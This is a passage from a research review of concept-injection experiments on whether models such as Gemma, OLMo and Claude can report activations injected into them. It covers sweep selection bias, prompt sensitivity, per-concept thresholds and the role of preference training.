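A strength and layer that work for one set of concepts usually work about as well for similar ones. They carry over much less reliably to a new prompt. At its best setting, Gemma-3-27B names about a third of injected concepts, whether or not the researchers used those concepts to choose the setting, but changing the order of the questions reduces that to zero. Other models mostly fail even at settings chosen for them.

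### How much does picking the best setting inflate the result?

Suppose an experimenter tests 7 layers and 5 strengths, with 50 separate concepts for each of the 35 combinations, and the true success rate is 20% everywhere. Some combinations will do better than 20% by luck, and the experimenter will report the luckiest. The expected best result is roughly

$$p + z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.20 + 2.1\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.32$$

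Here $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of trials per combination. The highest of 35 random results typically lies $z \approx 2.1$ standard deviations above the mean. If the true rate were 5% for every combination, the best one would show about 12%. This inflation can also distort comparisons between models if each model is represented by its best result, as in Lindsey's comparison of Claude models.

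Real sweeps normally use the same concepts at every setting, which makes the inflation smaller. If the 50 concepts happen to be easy, they raise the results at all 35 settings, so their easiness doesn't add to the inflation from picking the best one. But the results may still be higher than they would be for concepts in general. Testing the chosen setting on new concepts checks for both problems.

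Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose a setting using 50 concepts and tested it on 100 new ones. Gemma succeeded on 19 of the original 50 (38.0%) and 33 of the new 100 (33.0%). The drop is in the expected direction, but samples of this size could differ by 16 points through chance alone. Their main figure of 34.7% combines the two sets. When they sampled five answers per concept instead of always taking the most probable next token, the average was 32.1%, so the result doesn't depend on one way of generating text.

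All 150 concepts were concrete, easily pictured things, such as a lighthouse or a penguin, and the test used the same prompt and grey image for the new concepts. It therefore provides little evidence about abstract concepts or other prompts.

Zou and colleagues separated choosing from testing more thoroughly, but they also filtered the concepts. They chose each model's layer and strength using 1,000 common words, then set those words aside. They tried the rest of the model's English vocabulary at the chosen setting, kept the 3,000 words whose positions the model found most accurately, tested those on more prompts, and kept the top 300. They divided these into sets of 100 for training, validation and testing. The final test used lists of tokens that had not been used to choose the setting or the concepts. Accuracies of 44% to 66% on this test show that the setting carries over to new token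 lists for concepts that already work well, but the test did not measure how many words in the vocabulary would work.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports most of its results on the same 500 concepts used to choose layer 37 and strength 4. This probably inflates those results only slightly, because chance should shift an average over 500 concepts by about two percentage points.

### Different concepts, different thresholds

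A setting with a stable average detection rate can still be wrong for many concepts. At layer 37 and strength 4, Gemma detects some concepts on every trial and others on none. The ranking of concepts by detection rate stayed fairly stable when Macar and colleagues changed the trial number in the prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

Which concepts are easiest to detect seems to depend on the model. Gemma is best at detecting vivid, concrete concepts, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. It never detects some abstract ones, including karma and skepticism, although it also misses pillows and silk. Lindsey found the opposite tendency in Claude Opus 4.1, using 50 concepts in each category. The model did best on abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition, though it had some success in every category.

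Both comparisons used a single strength, so a category might look hard only because it needs a different one. The table below uses invented data to show how an average can hide this. In it, each concept works at exactly two of the four strengths.

| Strength | Garlic | Bread | Karma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | Missed | Missed | 33% |
| 2 | Detected | Detected | Missed | 67% |
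| 4 | Missed | Detected | Detected | 67% |
| 8 | Missed | Missed | Detected | 33% |

The average is at least 33% across an eightfold range of strengths, although each concept works over only a twofold range. An experimenter who tested only strength 2 would conclude that the model cannot detect "karma". The 63 concepts that Gemma never detected at strength 4 might include some that it would detect at another strength, or some that it would miss at any strength. Plotting detection against strength for each concept would distinguish the two. To avoid inflating the results, the experimenter could choose each concept's strength using half of its trials and score it on the other half.

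The thresholds may differ partly because the model reads some vectors better than others. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and a closer match gives the earlier token more influence. Zou and colleagues examined the heads that control whether the model reports any position, comparing concepts their models localised well with concepts the models localised poorly. The largest component of the change in the keys was only 8% to 22% bigger for the well-localised concepts, but the query's response to that component was 20% to 80% bigger, mainly because the query and the component were better aligned.

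A stronger injection makes the change bigger but doesn't necessarily improve its alignment, so a badly aligned vector may need much more strength to have the same effect. For some concepts, that much strength could make the model's answers incoherent.

In Gemma, Macar and colleagues could predict 44.4% of the variation in detection rates between concepts using only the concept vectors. They could predict 62.4% using the activity of 4,500 features in later layers. Two vectors that look equally promising at the injection layer may still have different effects in later layers.

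### New wording

Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma and Qwen3-235B, keeping each model's setting fixed. One was Lindsey's original prompt. Another told the model to be conservative because only 20% of trials had an injection, although the true figure was 50%. With both prompts, the models detected a moderate share of injections and gave no false positives. A prompt that required the format "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No" suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

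Two prompts led to fewer detections and more false positives in both models. One described an injected thought as a strong association or something on the tip of the tongue. The other asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections. Claude Opus 4.1 also gave few answers that hinted at the concept when Lindsey asked it a similar question.

Detection also depends on the format of the conversation. Gemma's detection rate fell when the researchers removed the usual user and assistant markers or swapped the two roles, but it still gave no false positives. It did give false positives when they rewrote the exchange as a conversation between "Alice" and "Bob", or asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

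Even the trial number in the prompt can change the result. When the prompt says "Trial 30", Gemma reliably reports an injected thought about apples with no injection. The researchers measured the false-positive rate of zero only on trial numbers 1 to 10.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran five prompts at two layers of Gemma, keeping the relative strength at 0.2 and using a grey image. The table shows how often the model named the concept as a thought without also claiming to see it.

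| Prompt | Layer 33 | Layer 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0% | 34.7% |
| Asks about the injection before the image | 5.3% | 0% |
| Paraphrase of the standard prompt | 22.7% | 18.0% |
| Adds that most trials have no injection | 5.3% | 20.7% |
| Lindsey's introduction, adapted for images | 1.3% | 0% |

Layer 37 is clearly better with the standard prompt, but layer 33 does slightly better with the paraphrase. Of the two, only layer 33 works when the injection question comes first. A sweep with a different prompt could therefore have chosen a different layer. Holding out concepts does not protect against this, because the held-out test uses the same prompt as the sweep.

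The paraphrase also shows why a higher score is not always an improvement. With that prompt and no injection, Gemma still claimed an injected thought on 93% of the pictures of objects. It usually named something associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple or "loyalty" for a dog.

Two of the prompts reduced the score at layer 37 to zero, apparently for different reasons. To investigate, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked at injected trials with the standard prompt and calculated the average difference at layer 45 between activations that leaned towards "yes" and those that leaned towards "no". They then added this difference to the model's activations on concepts they had not used to calculate it.

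When the injection question came first, this addition raised correct reports from 0% to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The concept had been available to the model but had gone unreported. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the same addition raised "yes" answers to 39% but correct reports to only 2.7%. On 49% of trials, the model still named the concept as the object in the picture, so pushing it to say "yes" did not correct its mistake about where the concept came from.

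This method would be a poor general remedy because, with the standard prompt, it made the model claim an injection on 83% of trials that had none.

Lindsey saw a similar sensitivity when asking Claude what word it thought about while reading a sentence. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models substantially worse. Lindsey therefore treats success on that task as proof that the ability exists, but makes no claim about how general it is.

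### Something else to look at

Most injection experiments give the model little to process besides the question. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object, correct thought reports at layer 37 fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Detection also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, so trouble naming the concept does not fully explain the drop. With real photographs, correct reports fell from 41.7% to 1.9%.

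The object had much less effect on injections at layer 33, where the model still detected 45% and named the right concept as a thought on about 9% of trials. Layer 37 does four times as well as layer 33 with a blank image but only about a third as well with an object in view.

The picture already interferes before layer 25. Correct reports recovered to 33.3% when the researchers replaced its activations with those for the grey image from layer 15 upwards, but stayed below 3% when they started the replacement at layer 25.

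A richer context doesn't always make the task harder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, correct reports rose from 6.7% with a grey image to 16.0% when an object was visible. With the grey image, the model often reported the injected concept as the visible object. A real object may fill that part of the answer, so the model names the concept as its thought instead.

### New models

Researchers usually repeat the sweep for each model instead of reusing another model's setting. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for six vision-language models. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did better than steering alone. LLaVA could not follow the steering-only prompt, so they could not make that comparison for it.

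Each model had its own setting, so reusing Gemma's can't explain the failures. Starting the injection before the question didn't help at the three layers and two strengths tested per model. But a coarse sweep could have missed a range of working settings as narrow as Gemma's.

Model size does not explain the pattern in any simple way. Qwen3.5-35B has more parameters than Gemma-3-27B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

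Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best among the Claude models, but the others' performance did not closely follow their general capability. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same pretrained models but are then trained differently to minimise refusals. Some of these often claimed injections that had not happened, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 named injected concepts significantly more often than they gave false positives. Models with the same pretraining can therefore behave quite differently on this task.

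Pretraining alone does not seem to be enough. None of the base Claude models that Lindsey tested gave correct reports more often than false positives, which fits the result for the base version of Gemma.

### The role of preference training

The published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B allow a closer look. After pretraining, the model learned to imitate example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning. Its preference training then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A simplified form of the loss that DPO minimises is

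$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(y_{\text{preferred}}) - \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer $y$, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how much the gap counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The full version measures these changes against a fixed copy of the original model.

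Macar and colleagues tested the official versions, then trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 preference pairs. All results below are for layer 25 and strength 4.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| Same, with preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
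| Same, with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

A negative number means the model claimed an injection more often without one than with one. This may be partly because injection makes some answers incoherent, and the grader counts those as no detection.

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than what the answers are about. Training only on multilingual examples gave a gain of 14.9 points, and training only on maths gave 7.8. When any one type of data was removed, the gain was still at least 8.3 points. There is no sign that the model needed examples about its own internal states.

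The effect is modest. Even after the researchers' standard DPO, OLMo both detected and named only 7.0% of injected concepts. The +14.4 came from the best of three values of $\beta$, and the highest $\beta$ gave −0.3. When the researchers applied DPO to the base version of Gemma, they gained at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model, so other parts of Google's training must contribute a lot.

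Preference training may mainly teach the model when to say "no". OLMo's false positives fell to about zero at the DPO stage. In Gemma, the gate features that support a default "no" respond clearly to injection strength in the finished model but much more weakly in the base model. Base models may lack a reliable "no" more than they lack information about the injection, since Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 32B could often tell which sentence had received the vector.

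Because training matters this much, older results are a weak guide to newer models. None of the five studies in this section sweeps a frontier model released in 2026. The newest Claude model in Lindsey's comparison is Opus 4.1, from 2025, and the Qwen3.5 models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested are much smaller than frontier models.

### What a sweep should report

The five studies differ in how they chose their settings and in how much evidence they have about false positives.

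| Study | Concepts used to choose the setting | Concepts used for the main result | Trials without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | 50 | The same 50 | 100 per production model |
| Macar and colleagues | 500 | The same 500 | Trial numbers 1 to 10 only |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 821 | The same 821, averaged over strengths | 30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama |
| Zou and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 others, from the 300 best | 30 per label format |
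| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 50 | The same 50 plus 100 others | 972 |

A published sweep should include the result for every strength and layer, including those where nothing worked, so that readers can see whether the best setting is part of a broad region or an isolated high result. It should give strengths relative to the length of the activation, and report the lengths of the activations and raw vectors at each layer so that others can convert the strengths. Results for individual concepts would show whether thresholds differ between concepts, which an average can hide.

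The main rate should count incoherent answers as failures, and the coherence rate should appear next to it so that readers can exclude those answers if they prefer.

Trials without an injection don't depend on strength or layer, so one large set can be used for every combination of the two. Each prompt needs its own set, though, because changing the wording or labels can change the false-positive rate. Lederman and Mahowald found no false positives in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, which is consistent with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%.

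Experimenters need to test random vectors and control questions at every strength and layer, which takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% detection rate from a 20% control rate, they need about 290 trials of each kind, or about 20,000 trials across 35 settings. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injected trials on Qwen in their main experiment, so at least some groups can run sweeps of this size.

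Experimenters can use less compute by running a small sweep first, choosing a setting, and running most of the trials at that setting and nearby ones. They should fix the setting, prompt and grading rules before the final test, then use new concepts and at least one new wording of the prompt. If they adjust the setting again after seeing the results, the next test should also use fresh concepts and wording.
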